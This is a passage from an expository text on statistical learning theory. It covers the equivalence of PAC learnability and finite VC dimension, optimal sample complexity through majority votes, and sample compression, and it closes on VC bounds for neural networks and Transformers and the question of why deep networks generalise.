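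In chaining, coarse levels have a few long steps, while fine levels have many steps that are too short to contribute much to the bound. A plain union bound is looser because it combines the number of patterns at the finest level with the length of the vectors at the coarsest.

### Properties that stand or fall together

All the parts of the *fundamental theorem of statistical learning* are now in place. For a class C of yes/no rules that meets the measurability condition, the following are equivalent:

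- C has finite VC dimension.
- C has uniform convergence, with a sample size that does not depend on the distribution.
- Every ERM learner is an agnostic PAC learner for C.
- C is agnostic PAC learnable.
- Every ERM learner PAC learns C in the realizable case.
- C is PAC learnable.

Most of the implications are easy. If C has uniform convergence, every ERM learner succeeds in the agnostic case, by the argument with ε/2. If every ERM learner succeeds, C is learnable, because an ERM learner always exists. The sample error is a multiple of 1/m, so some concept attains the lowest value. An agnostic learner also works in the realizable case.

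Two of the implications are harder to prove. The proof that PAC learnability implies finite VC dimension uses the unseen points of a shattered set, and the proof that finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence uses a double sample. *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, a set of lecture slides, arranges four of the properties in a ring, so four implications are enough to show that they are equivalent. Uniform convergence implies that ERM succeeds, which implies PAC learnability, which implies finite VC dimension, which in turn implies uniform convergence.

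By the theorem, PAC learnability implies more than its definition requires. The definition only asks for a learner that succeeds when some concept in C fits the labels perfectly, and that learner may use any method and output any rule. Yet if such a learner exists, ERM also works, even with arbitrary labels. A cleverer learner can need fewer examples than ERM, but it cannot learn a class that ERM cannot.

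A class that can be learned to error 1/8 with probability 7/8 can be learned to every accuracy. Suppose some learner can do this with 50 examples, for every target and every distribution. Then C cannot shatter 100 points, because by the impossibility theorem the learner's error would otherwise exceed 1/8 with probability at least 1/7 for some target and distribution. So d is at most 99, and C is learnable to every accuracy because d is finite. For any class, either a number of examples of order (1/ε) ln(1/ε) is enough for fixed d and δ, or no number is.

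The equivalence is specific to yes/no labels. *Understanding Machine Learning* gives a class with infinitely many labels that one ERM learner learns and another does not. *Scale-Sensitive Shattering* (2026) studies real-valued functions, for which the fat-shattering dimension, measured at a chosen scale, replaces VC dimension.

### Convergence under one fixed distribution

Uniform convergence in the theorem means one sample size for all distributions. If D is fixed, sample errors may converge for every concept at once even though the VC dimension is infinite. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found the exact condition for this. Let N be the number of labellings that C produces on m random points from D, and define the *entropy*

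H(m) = the expected value of log₂ N.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved that H(m)/m always tends to a limit between 0 and 1, and that the frequencies converge uniformly under D if and only if the limit is 0.

If the limit is 0, then for any small γ the number of labellings of the 2m points is very probably below 2^(γm). The shuffle then gives a bound of 2^(γm) × 2e^(−ε²m/8), which tends to zero when γ is small enough. If the limit is positive, a sharper use of the Sauer–Shelah argument shows that a large sample very probably has a shattered subset containing a fixed fraction of its points. Whichever way the shuffle divides that subset, some concept contains exactly its members in the first half, so that concept's frequencies in the two halves differ by a fixed amount. Vapnik and Chervonenkis conclude that for some ε the probability of a deviation above ε tends to 1.

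The growth function is a maximum over all samples, and the entropy is an average over the samples that D produces, so H(m) is at most log₂ Π(m). Finite VC dimension therefore makes H(m)/m tend to 0 for every D, with a bound on the speed that does not depend on D. With infinite VC dimension, whether H(m)/m tends to 0 depends on D, and convex polygons illustrate both cases.

If D is uniform on a circle, C shatters every sample of distinct points, so H(m) = m and convergence fails. The polygon whose corners are the sample points contains the whole sample but has probability zero under D, so its sample frequency and its probability differ by 1, the largest possible gap.

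Convergence holds if D is uniform on a square. Divide the square into k × k equal cells. The boundary of a convex polygon passes through at most about 8k of them, and every other cell lies entirely inside or entirely outside. We can describe the labelling of a large sample by recording the type of each cell, which takes at most 2k² bits, and the label of each point in a boundary cell, which takes one bit per point. About m/k² points fall in each cell, so these labels take at most about 8m/k bits. H(m)/m therefore falls to 8/k or below as m grows. This is true for every k, so the limit is 0.

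The class of all sets of positive integers has infinite VC dimension but satisfies the entropy condition under every distribution on its domain. A sample with n distinct integers has 2^n labellings, so H(m) is the expected number of distinct integers in a sample of size m. For any distribution D and any γ > 0, some finite set of N integers has probability at least 1 − γ. The sample contains at most N distinct integers from that set and, on average, at most γm from outside it, so H(m)/m is at most N/m + γ. H(m)/m therefore tends to 0 as m grows, but the sample size needed to make it small depends on D and can be arbitrarily large. With 10,000 examples, H(m)/m is 0.10 if D is uniform on the first thousand integers and 0.995 if D is uniform on the first million.

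## How many examples does a class of VC dimension d need?

Every learner for a class of finite VC dimension d needs at least order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, as the rare-point and two-point arguments showed. The double-sample proof showed that order (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε is enough for every consistent learner. The d terms differ by a factor of ln(1/ε), which is 4.6 for an error of 1% and 13.8 for an error of one in a million. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed this gap after more than 25 years by describing a learner that matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. Simpler learners have matched it since, and the simplest is a vote among three consistent hypotheses.

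### A consistent learner that needs the logarithm

Let the domain be the numbers from 1 to 999, and let C contain every set of at most ten of them, so C has VC dimension 10. Suppose the target is the empty set and D is uniform, so every example has the label 0. Any ten numbers missing from the sample then form a concept that fits the data. A consistent learner that outputs such a set whenever it can has an error of 10/999, just above 1%, until fewer than ten numbers remain unseen.

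That takes many draws, because most of them repeat numbers already in the sample. Each number is still unseen after m draws with probability (1 − 1/999)^m, so the average count of unseen numbers falls to ten only after about 4,600 draws. In general, with about d/ε equally likely points, this learner needs about (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. Some consistent learners therefore do need the logarithmic factor in the classical bound.

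Another consistent learner does much better on the same class. It labels a number 1 only if the sample contains that number with the label 1, so it errs only on positive numbers missing from the sample. A positive number with probability p adds p(1 − p)^m, which is always less than 1/(em), to the expected error. The expected error is therefore below d/(em) for every target and distribution, and 368 examples bring it down to 1% when d = 10.

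In this class the better learner is also proper, but a small change to the class makes every proper learner need many more examples. Let the domain have 509 numbers, and let C contain only the sets of *exactly* ten. Choose the target at random and let D be uniform on the 499 numbers outside it. All labels are again 0, and a proper learner has to name ten numbers without being able to tell the target numbers from the other unseen ones. If u numbers outside the target are unseen, a random choice of ten unseen numbers is wrong on an average of 10u/(10 + u) numbers, and no other choice does better. The average error falls to 1% only when u is about ten, which takes about 1,950 examples. The learner that outputs only the positive numbers it has seen outputs the empty set here, which makes no mistakes but is not in C.

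For some classes, every proper learner needs on the order of (d ln(1/ε) + ln(1/δ))/ε examples, as Larsen notes in *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (2022). In *Efficient Optimal PAC Learning* (2025), Høgsgaard credits this result to a 2020 paper by Bousquet, Hanneke, Moran and Zhivotovskiy, whose construction works for every d. An optimal learner for all classes must therefore be improper, even though the target is known to lie in C.

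### Predicting one label at a time

Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth found the first general method without the factor ln(1/ε), and published it in full in 1994. Their *one-inclusion graph* predictor takes the m labelled examples and one new object, and predicts only that object's label, without choosing a concept.

The predictor builds a graph whose vertices are the labellings that C produces on the m + 1 points, with an edge between any two that differ on exactly one point. It then gives every edge a direction, without using any labels. If the sample determines the new object's label, the predictor outputs that label. Otherwise two labellings fit the sample. They differ only on the new object, so an edge joins them, and the predictor outputs the new object's label in the labelling that the edge points to.

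Suppose that at most d edges lead out of each vertex. The true labelling of the m + 1 points is one of the vertices, and the prediction is wrong only if the edge for the new object leads out of that vertex. At most d of the m + 1 points have such an edge. All the points come from the same distribution, so the new object is equally likely to be any of them, and the expected error is at most d/(m + 1).

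Such directions exist because the graph has at most d times as many edges as vertices. We prove this by the induction from the Sauer–Shelah lemma. Removing one point x splits the set F of labellings into A and B, with |F| = |A| + |B|. Exactly |B| edges join labellings that differ at x, and every other edge corresponds to an edge in A or in B. By induction, F has at most d|A| + (d − 1)|B| + |B| = d|F| edges. The same bound holds for every subset of the vertices, so Hall's marriage theorem lets us assign each edge to one of its ends with no vertex getting more than d. We then direct each edge out of the vertex it is assigned to.

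For thresholds the graph is a path, and we can direct every edge towards the labelling with fewer ones. The predictor then acts as if the cut-off were just after the largest positive example. It errs only when the new object is positive and larger than every positive example.

A small expected error does not rule out a large error on a few samples. Hanneke gives a sample size of order (d/ε) ln(1/δ) for a modified version of the method. This multiplies d by ln(1/δ), while the lower bound only adds them. Warmuth conjectured in 2004 that the method was fully optimal, but Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri, Shetty and Zhivotovskiy showed in 2023 that it is not always optimal. According to Høgsgaard, they also proved that a majority vote of many such predictors is optimal. The method can be slow because it works with all the labellings of the points, and for half-planes and 100 examples there can be 10,102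 of them.

### Votes among consistent hypotheses

Hans Simon came close to the lower bound in 2015 with majority votes. His argument starts from two hypotheses, g and h, that a consistent learner produces from separate samples of m examples. Let p be the error of h. About pm of the examples for g fall in the error region of h, and g labels all of them correctly. Within this region g is therefore a consistent hypothesis with about pm examples, so the classical bound limits its error there to order (d/(pm)) ln(pm/d). Multiplying by p gives the probability that both are wrong on the same object, which is at most of order

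(d/m) ln(pm/d).

The error p is at most of order (d/m) ln(m/d), so the logarithm becomes ln ln(m/d). With 1,000 examples per dimension, ln(m/d) is 6.9 and its logarithm is 1.9. A majority vote among three hypotheses errs only where at least two of them err, so its error is of this smaller order. Simon extended the argument to 2K − 1 hypotheses, whose majority vote errs only where at least K of them err. This replaces the logarithm with one iterated K times, but the constant factor grows at least as fast as 4^K.

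Hanneke removed the logarithm by training the voting hypotheses on overlapping data. The algorithm divides the sample into quarters S₀, S₁, S₂ and S₃, and trains three groups of hypotheses. Every hypothesis in group 1 is trained on all of S₂ and S₃ but none of S₁. Likewise, group 2 leaves out S₂ and group 3 leaves out S₃. Within each group, the algorithm divides S₀ again by the same rule, and continues until at most three examples are left to divide. The output is the majority vote of all the hypotheses.

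The proof is an induction on the sample size. Suppose group 1's own vote has error at most 4c(d + ln(1/δ))/m, as the induction hypothesis gives for a quarter of the data. This vote is independent of S₁, while every hypothesis in groups 2 and 3 fits S₁. In Simon's argument, the number of examples in the error region is now of order c(d + ln(1/δ)), so the logarithm depends on the constant c and no longer on m. If the whole vote is wrong on an object, at least one group's vote is wrong, and so are at least a quarter of the hypotheses in the other two groups. The total error is therefore at most 12 times the largest overlap. The overlap grows only like ln c, so a large enough c completes the induction. Hanneke takes c = 1,800, which gives an error of at most

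1,800 (d + ln(18/δ))/(m + 1)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of hypotheses is about m^0.79, which is large for an algorithm that trains each of them on two thirds of the data.

Larsen proved that *bagging*, an already widely used method that Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, is optimal too. Bagging draws random samples from the training set with replacement, trains a consistent hypothesis on each, and takes a majority vote. On the order of ln(m/δ) hypotheses are enough. Hanneke's argument doesn't carry over directly, because even a moderate number of random samples together contain almost all the data, which leaves few independent examples for testing a group's vote. Larsen instead compares the actual vote with a hypothetical vote of the hypotheses trained on all possible random samples. The error of bagging is at most 1/m plus the probability that no more than two thirds of these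 hypotheses are right on a new example, and Larsen bounds that probability.

### Three hypotheses are enough

In 2024 Aden-Ali, Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy studied the simplest vote. They split the sample into three equal blocks, trained a consistent hypothesis on each, and took the majority. They proved that its expected error has the optimal order d/n, where n is the total number of examples, but their high-probability bound had an extra doubly logarithmic factor. They conjectured that this factor was unnecessary. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved the conjecture in June 2026:

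For every class C of VC dimension d ≥ 1, every target in C, every distribution D and every δ, the majority vote has error at most 10⁷ (d + ln(1/δ))/n with probability at least 1 − δ, where n is the number of examples.

The theorem allows any deterministic rule for choosing a consistent hypothesis, including the wasteful rule for sets of ten numbers. The three learners that vote among consistent hypotheses differ greatly in cost. For n = 1,048,576 and δ = 0.01:

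| Learner | Hypotheses to train | Examples for each | Constant in the error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanneke's recursion | 59,049 | about 699,000 | 1,800 |
| Bagging | 345 | from about 21,000 | not specified |
| Majority of three | 3 | about 350,000 | 10⁷ |

Høgsgaard's own optimal learner reduces the cost in another way, by training on only 550d examples at a time.

The proof starts from the error regions E₁, E₂ and E₃ of the three hypotheses. The majority is wrong on an object exactly when at least two of the three are wrong there, so

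error of the vote ≤ Pr[E₁ ∩ E₂] + Pr[E₂ ∩ E₃] + Pr[E₁ ∩ E₃].

Let p(x) be the probability, over the random choice of a block of m = n/3 examples, that the hypothesis learned from the block is wrong on x. The expected error of one hypothesis is the average of p(x) over D. Two blocks are independent, so the hypotheses learned from them are both wrong on x with probability p(x)², and the expected overlap of their errors is the average of p(x)² over D. Squaring makes a small p(x) much smaller, so the overlap can be large only if many objects have a large p(x).

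A consistent learner cannot have many such objects. For a number a between 0 and 1, let G be the set of objects with p(x) > a, and let β be the probability of G under D. The hypothesis is wrong on more than a fraction a of G on average, so with probability at least a/2 it is wrong on more than a/2 of G. But a block contains about βm examples from G, and the hypothesis labels all of them correctly. The double-sample bound, applied inside G, makes such a large error there unlikely. Its probability is at most 2 (26/a)^(2d) e^(−aβm/16). Both statements can hold only if

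β ≤ (160/(am)) (d ln(e/a) + 1).

The average of p(x)² is the integral of 2aβ from a = 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound on β, so the integral is at most 320(2d + 1)/m, with no logarithm of m. The expected error of a single hypothesis is the integral of β without the factor a, so the 1/a remains and small values of a produce a logarithm.

For example, suppose the wasteful learner for sets of at most ten numbers always picks the ten lowest unseen numbers, so its mistakes on different blocks tend to overlap. If it trains once on 4,200 examples, it is usually still wrong on ten numbers. If it trains on three blocks of 1,400, each of the three hypotheses is wrong on ten numbers, but on average only about five numbers get the wrong label from two or more of them. The vote's error is therefore about 0.5%, half that of the single hypothesis.

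A bound on the expected overlap does not show that a large overlap is rare enough. For this, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy bound the average of the overlap's q-th power, for any whole number q. This average is the probability that q fresh objects all fall in both error regions, so it equals the average of the squared probability that one hypothesis is wrong on all q. They write that probability as a product, in which each factor is the probability of being wrong on the next object given mistakes on all the earlier ones. The bound on β still holds under this condition, with an additional term that grows as the condition becomes rarer. Repeating the integral q times gives

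(average of overlap^q)^(1/q) ≤ 62,400 (d + q)/m.

The proof ends by setting q to ln(1/δ), rounded up, and applying Markov's inequality. Adding the three overlaps and replacing m by n/3 raises the constant from 62,400 to 561,600. Markov's inequality multiplies this by e, and rounding q adds at most a factor of 2. This gives about three million, which is rounded up to 10⁷. Rawal had found a longer proof first. The short recursion came from repeated runs of a language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, on a list of hints drawn from that proof.

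### What a constant of ten million means

For half-planes with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem requires about 600 million examples. The classical bound guarantees the same accuracy for a single consistent hypothesis with 729. The new bound lacks the classical bound's logarithm, so it eventually becomes tighter, but only when n/d exceeds a number with about 1.5 million digits. For Hanneke's learner, whose constant is 1,800, the crossover comes when n/d is around 10^270, which is also beyond any real data set.

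Most of the constant probably comes from the proof rather than the vote. But voting can increase the error when the consistent learner is already good. For example, suppose a learner for thresholds places the cut-off just after the largest positive example. Under a uniform distribution, its expected error on n examples is about 1/n. If we instead train it three times on n/3 examples each, the majority vote is the threshold with the middle of the three cut-offs, and its expected error is about 2.5/n. So the theorem gives no reason to split a small sample into thirds. It establishes how the required sample size grows with d, ε and δ, and shows that voting among three training runs protects against an unlucky choice of consistent hypothesis.

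Hanneke and Wang (2026), in *The optimal information complexity of VC Learning*, obtain the optimal expected error differently, using an information bound. They take n pairs of labelled points, train on a random member of each pair, and measure how much the learner's mistakes on all 2n points reveal about which points it trained on. For a consistent learner, the bound on this information is of order d ln n. A randomised vote of five hypotheses lowers the bound to order d if the method that trains them already has optimal expected error, as the one-inclusion graph predictor does.

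### When the labels come from outside the class

The agnostic case has no such gap. Chaining shows that ERM already reaches the optimal order (d + ln(1/δ))/ε², so voting cannot improve it. A badly chosen consistent hypothesis has an error of order (d/m) ln(m/d), while random variation in noisy labels can add error of order √(d/m) for an agnostic learner. The noise term is always larger, since ln t < √t for every positive t, including t = m/d, so the logarithm does not change the order.

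Even without noise, every concept in C may get some labels wrong. For example, a detailed medical scan may determine whether an abnormality is present, but by a rule too complicated to be in C. Ben-David and colleagues study this intermediate case, in which a fixed function labels each object but need not belong to C. As in the agnostic case, the learner's error must be within ε of that of the best concept in C.

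The required sample size then depends on the *diameter* K of C, the largest number of objects on which two concepts in C disagree. The class of sets of at most ten numbers has diameter 20, because two disjoint sets of ten differ on all 20 members. Thresholds and rectangles have infinite diameter. In 2014 Ben-David and Urner showed that if the diameter is infinite, the sample size grows at least as fast as 1/ε², and that for every d some class of VC dimension d needs on the order of d/ε² examples. For finite K, they found a learner that works purely by memorising labels and needs K/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors.

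The 2026 result reduces this to

K^(1/3)/ε,

again up to logarithmic factors, and with d and δ fixed. For fixed δ the dependence on d is K^(1/3) d^(2/3)/ε, and Ben-David and colleagues construct classes for every d and every large enough K that need this many examples. The expression is smaller than the agnostic d/ε² when K is below d/ε³. For ε = 0.01 and d = 1 that means a diameter below a million.

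Their learner combines ERM with memorisation. It finds the concept in C with the fewest mistakes on the sample, but keeps the observed label for every object in the sample. The cube root comes from the case of two concepts that disagree on K equally likely objects. Let q be the total probability of these objects, and suppose the better concept labels slightly more than half of them correctly. A sample of n examples contains about nq of them, so ERM can choose the worse concept when the better one's advantage has relative size 1/√(nq). This mistake adds about √(q/n) to the error. Memorised labels reduce the error by about nq²/(2K), because the learner has seen a fraction nq/K of the objects and the chosen concept is wrong on about half of those. The increase exceeds the reduction only if q is at most of order K^(2/3)/n, and for such q the increase is at most of order K^(1/3)/n. With K = 1,000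 and n = 1,000, the hardest case has q around 0.1 and an excess error of around 1%.

When the diameter is infinite, Ben-David and colleagues give lower and upper bounds on the factor that multiplies 1/ε². The lower bound is the largest number of arbitrarily large groups of objects that C can label in every combination, with all objects in a group getting the same label. The upper bound is the smallest VC dimension that C can be reduced to by changing each concept on a bounded number of objects. Whether the two bounds are always equal is an open question.

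### Compressing the sample

A *sample compression scheme* of size k for C has two functions. The first selects at most k examples from any sample labelled by a concept in C, and the second builds from them a rule that labels the whole sample correctly, however long it is. For rectangles four examples are enough, one extreme positive example for each side. As *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains, the rule depends on random examples, so the proof has to cover every possible selection. If we fix the positions of the k selected examples, the other m − k are independent of the rule, and a rule with error above ε labels them all correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^(m−k). A union bound over the possible selections then limits the error without requiring accurate sample errors for the other concepts in C. For rectangles it gives 205 examples at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05,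 against 931 from the double-sample bound. *Sample Compression, Learnability, and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Floyd and Warmuth, 1995) asked whether every class of VC dimension d has a scheme of size order d. *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Moran and Yehudayoff, 2015) gave the first bound that depends on d alone, but it was exponential in d. *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, November 2026) reduced it to order d² log² d examples plus order d log² d extra bits, with a proof that an AI system running on Gemini 4 Carbon found autonomously. The rebuilt rule is a weighted vote of concepts in C and need not belong to C. *Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) constructs schemes whose rebuilt rule is always in C, at a size exponential in d, and states that the conjectured linear bound is still open.

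## How does VC dimension compare with the number of hypotheses and the number of parameters?

The VC dimension d and log₂|C| both measure the richness of a finite class C, and d is never more than log₂|C|. If the objects are strings of n bits, applying the Sauer–Shelah lemma to all 2^n strings gives |C| ≤ (e2^n/d)^d, so log₂|C| is at most dn whenever d is 3 or more. The ratio of log₂|C| to d is close to n for some classes and close to 1 for others.

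### Weighted votes and conjunctions

A *linear threshold function* of n yes/no variables gives each variable a weight, adds up the weights of the variables that are "yes", and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a cut-off. A majority vote is an example. These functions are half-spaces restricted to strings of zeros and ones. Blumer and colleagues cite a proof that the number of these functions lies between 2^(n(n−1)/2) and 2^(n²), so counting them gives a sample size of order n². Their VC dimension is only n + 1. It is at most n + 1 because that is the VC dimension of all half-spaces in n dimensions, and at least n + 1 because half-spaces shatter the set containing the origin and the n unit points, which are all strings of zeros and ones.

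For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and with 2^(n²) as the value of |C|, the bounds for a consistent learner are roughly:

| Variables n | Counting | VC formula | VC inequality solved numerically |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 720 | 6,200 | 2,300 |
| 100 | 69,000 | 57,000 | 20,500 |
| 1,000 | 6.9 million | 560,000 | 202,000 |

A more careful count would not close the gap, because even the lower limit on |C| gives about 3.5 million examples at n = 1,000. For small n, counting gives a better bound than the VC formula because its constants are smaller. The VC formula gives fewer examples only from n = 82, and the numerical solution only from n = 31. Blumer and colleagues remark that counting is also often easier, since it does not require the VC dimension.

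A *conjunction of literals* requires some variables to be "yes" and some to be "no", and ignores the rest. Each of the n variables has three options, so |C| = 3^n and log₂|C| is about 1.58n. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues show that d is at least n, because the class shatters the n strings that contain exactly one zero. This is the earlier argument for strings with exactly k zeros, with k = 1.

For conjunctions, then, counting hypotheses loses only a constant factor. With n = 100 and the same ε and δ, the counting bound is 1,129 examples, while the VC formula gives at least 56,000. VC dimension still gives the lower bound of 71 examples, which comes from the uniform distribution on a shattered set.

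The *k-decision list* lies between these extremes. It is a list of conjunctions of at most k conditions, each with an answer, and it outputs the answer for the first conjunction that holds. For fixed δ, counting hypotheses gives a sample size of order (n^k ln n)/ε, and VC dimension gives one of order (n^k ln(1/ε))/ε. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues suggest using whichever bound has the smaller logarithm, so the better method depends on the accuracy required.

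### One weight can hold many labels

The number of adjustable parameters can be far smaller or far larger than the VC dimension. The sine class has one parameter and infinite VC dimension. A threshold whose cut-off is the sum of a hundred adjustable numbers has a hundred parameters and VC dimension 1.

A *neural network* consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the products and an adjustable constant, and applies a fixed *activation function* to the result. The sign of the final output gives the label. Let W be the number of weights, including the constants, and L the number of layers.

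Suppose first that every unit is a hard threshold, which outputs 1 if its weighted sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A unit with w weights is a half-space of VC dimension w, so on m points it can produce at most (em)^w lists of outputs. Once the outputs of the earlier layers are fixed, the same limit holds for each unit in the next layer. Multiplying over all units shows that a network with W weights in total produces at most (em)^W labellings. Shattering the m points requires 2^m labellings, so for W = 1,000, m can be at most about 15,350. In general the VC dimension is at most of order W log W, whatever the depth. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, credit this upper bound to Cover and to Baum and Haussler, and credit Maass with networks that reach it up to a constant factor.

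Depth affects the VC dimension of networks of *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU can pass on a number with many digits, and later layers can read the digits one after another. Bartlett and colleagues use this to shatter n × m points, each a pair (j, i). For each j, the network has one weight whose i-th binary digit is the label of (j, i). The first layer selects the weight and the remaining layers extract the digits. For n = 1,000 and m = 10, a network with 1,322 weights and 53 layers shatters 10,000 points.

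Extracting several digits at a time makes the construction more efficient. Bartlett and colleagues prove that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with W weights and L layers lies between constant multiples of

WL log(W/L) and WL log W.

Unless the number of layers is almost as large as the number of weights, the two expressions differ only by a constant factor.

### Transformers

Language models use a different design, the *Transformer*. Its input is a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words), and its *attention* layers let each position gather information from other positions. The same weights serve inputs of any length, so the number of parameters does not depend on T, though the VC dimension may.

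Yang, Srebro and Li show in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* that Transformers with *hard attention*, in which each position reads only from the position with the highest score, have a small VC dimension. It is at most of order LW log(TW), and for some of these Transformers it is at least of order LW log(TW/L).

The proof of the upper bound fixes N input sequences and treats the output as a function of the weights. The computation branches at each ReLU, which is either on or off, and at each attention step, which selects one position. The sign of a polynomial in the weights determines each branch. These signs divide the W-dimensional weight space into regions, and within each region the output is a polynomial in the weights.

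We now count the regions and the labellings inside each one. Warren's theorem bounds the number of sign patterns of p polynomials of degree D in W variables by (constant × pD/W)^W. Attention needs up to about NWT³ polynomials per layer, because each of at most W attention units compares every pair of positions for each of T reading positions. Multiplying over the L layers bounds the logarithm of the number of labellings by a quantity of order WL log(NTW). The network can shatter the N sequences only if this logarithm is at least N, which gives the upper bound.

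The lower bound uses inputs that contain a table of labellings. With T = 1,025, for example, 1,024 positions can list every labelling of ten points, and a weight stores the position to read, so one lookup supplies ten labels. A weight can store L such positions, one for each layer, so about W weights can shatter on the order of WL log T points.

Practical Transformers use *softmax* attention, a weighted average over all positions whose weights use the exponential function. The polynomial argument therefore doesn't apply, and the best known upper bound grows like a power of T rather than like log T.

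### Why almost every fixed network has finite VC dimension

A general theorem also covers softmax, though it gives no useful number. In *Every Feedforward Neural Network Definable in an o-Minimal Structure*, Kratsios, Cousins and colleagues (2026) use o-minimality, an idea from mathematical logic. The idea applies to the collection of all sets that can be built with "and", "or", "not" and "there exists" from polynomial equations and inequalities, and perhaps also from the graphs of further functions such as the exponential. The collection is *o-minimal* if every set of real numbers in it is a finite union of points and intervals. Adding the exponential function preserves this property, but adding the sine function destroys it because sin x = 0 has infinitely many separate solutions.

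If a network has a single weight a and is definable in an o-minimal structure, then for each input, the values of a that give the label 1 form a finite union of points and intervals, and one number k bounds the number of these pieces for every input. For m inputs, the pieces have at most 2km endpoints, which divide the line into at most 4km + 1 parts, counting the endpoints themselves. All the values of a in one part give the same labels, so the network produces at most 4km + 1 labellings, far fewer than 2^m when m is large. In the sine class, by contrast, the label of a single input switches infinitely often as a grows.

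Kratsios and colleagues prove the result for any number of weights of any size. It covers standard image networks and Transformers with a fixed input length. It does not cover networks that run for an unlimited number of steps, and no single bound holds for networks of every size. Kratsios and colleagues conclude that finite VC dimension is too coarse a property to distinguish one modern architecture from another.

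### Weights with finitely many bits

All these results let weights be arbitrary real numbers. A network with W weights of b bits each has at most 2^(bW) settings, so

d ≤ bW.

This limit holds for every activation function and depth, so the ReLU network that shatters 10,000 points with 1,322 weights needs at least eight bits per weight. For large, deep networks, bW is usually far below the expression for real weights, so counting gives the better limit on the VC dimension itself. With a billion weights and 100 layers, for example, L log₂ W is about 3,000, while b is typically 16 or 32.

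Even with this limit, a network with a billion 16-bit weights could have a VC dimension of up to 16 billion, and the realizable counting bound gives a sample size of about 111 billion examples at ε = 0.1. An upper limit on d does not prove that d is large, so it does not settle whether the trained networks people use are that flexible.

### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, settled this with a simple experiment. They took CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes with 50,000 training images, and replaced every label by a random one. They then trained standard networks on the images exactly as before. The results without any *regularisation* (techniques meant to discourage overfitting) were:

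| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

The networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new images, because random labels are unpredictable. When trained on the true labels, the same networks did far better than chance on new images.

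A guarantee that depends only on the class and the number of examples has to hold for both true and random labels. On random labels, training and test accuracy differed by about 90 percentage points, so no such guarantee can bound the difference on true labels by less than that. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, a class that produces at least half of the yes/no labellings of 50,000 images has VC dimension at least 25,000. At a VC dimension of 25,000, the inequality from the double-sample proof requires about five million examples for ε = 0.1.

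Zhang and colleagues also prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + p weights can produce every labelling of any n distinct points in p dimensions. For 50,000 images of 3,072 colour values each, that comes to 103,072 weights, less than a tenth as many as in any network they trained.

None of this contradicts the theorem that ties learnability to VC dimension, because the theorem concerns the worst distribution. The impossibility proof uses random labels to show that such a distribution exists. A particular learner may still do well on photographs with their true labels. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) argue in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* that a guarantee over all distributions requires a class of finite VC dimension, but that good results are possible without such a class.

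The traditional advice to keep the class small is nevertheless less persuasive than it used to be. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe the *double descent* that Belkin and colleagues reported in 2019. As a model grows, its test error first falls and then rises until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. Beyond that size the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

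### Does restricting the class to what training finds help?

One response is to apply the theory to a smaller class. Training by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on the sample, may reach only a few of the functions a network can represent. The set of functions it reaches over all data sets is not small, because training can fit random labels. But the set it reaches on natural data might be small, and uniform convergence over that set might explain the success of trained networks.

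Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, construct cases in which even this fails. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few informative coordinates that determine its label y = ±1, and a very large number D of pure noise coordinates. After one step of gradient descent from zero on m examples, the classifier's score for a new input is 4y from the informative coordinates plus a noise term of typical size 32√(m/D). With D = 1,000m the noise is about 1, so the classifier gets the sign wrong on roughly 1 in 25,000 new inputs.

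On a training example, the noise coordinates contribute about 32y to the score, because the classifier has added that example's own noise to its weights. If we flip the sign of the noise in every training example and leave the informative coordinates and labels unchanged, each score becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets all the altered examples wrong. Yet the altered sample is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero.

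Uniform convergence requires that, once a fraction δ of samples is set aside, every classifier in the restricted class has sample error close to its true error on all the remaining samples. For δ up to 1/4, some original sample and its altered version both remain. The classifier trained on the original misclassifies every point in the altered sample, although its true error is near 0. The best possible uniform bound is therefore nearly 1, even though every classifier in the restricted class has a tiny true error.

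Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network trained to separate two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified every one, although its error on fresh points was small and kept falling with more training data. They conjecture that large networks learn boundaries that are simple overall, with many tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities rarely affect new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail.

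Nagarajan and Kolter note that their result concerns two-sided bounds. In their example, the sample error is misleading only because it is far too high, which is harmless. Their argument does not apply to one-sided bounds, which would be enough for a guarantee, but they know of no standard technique that is purely one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

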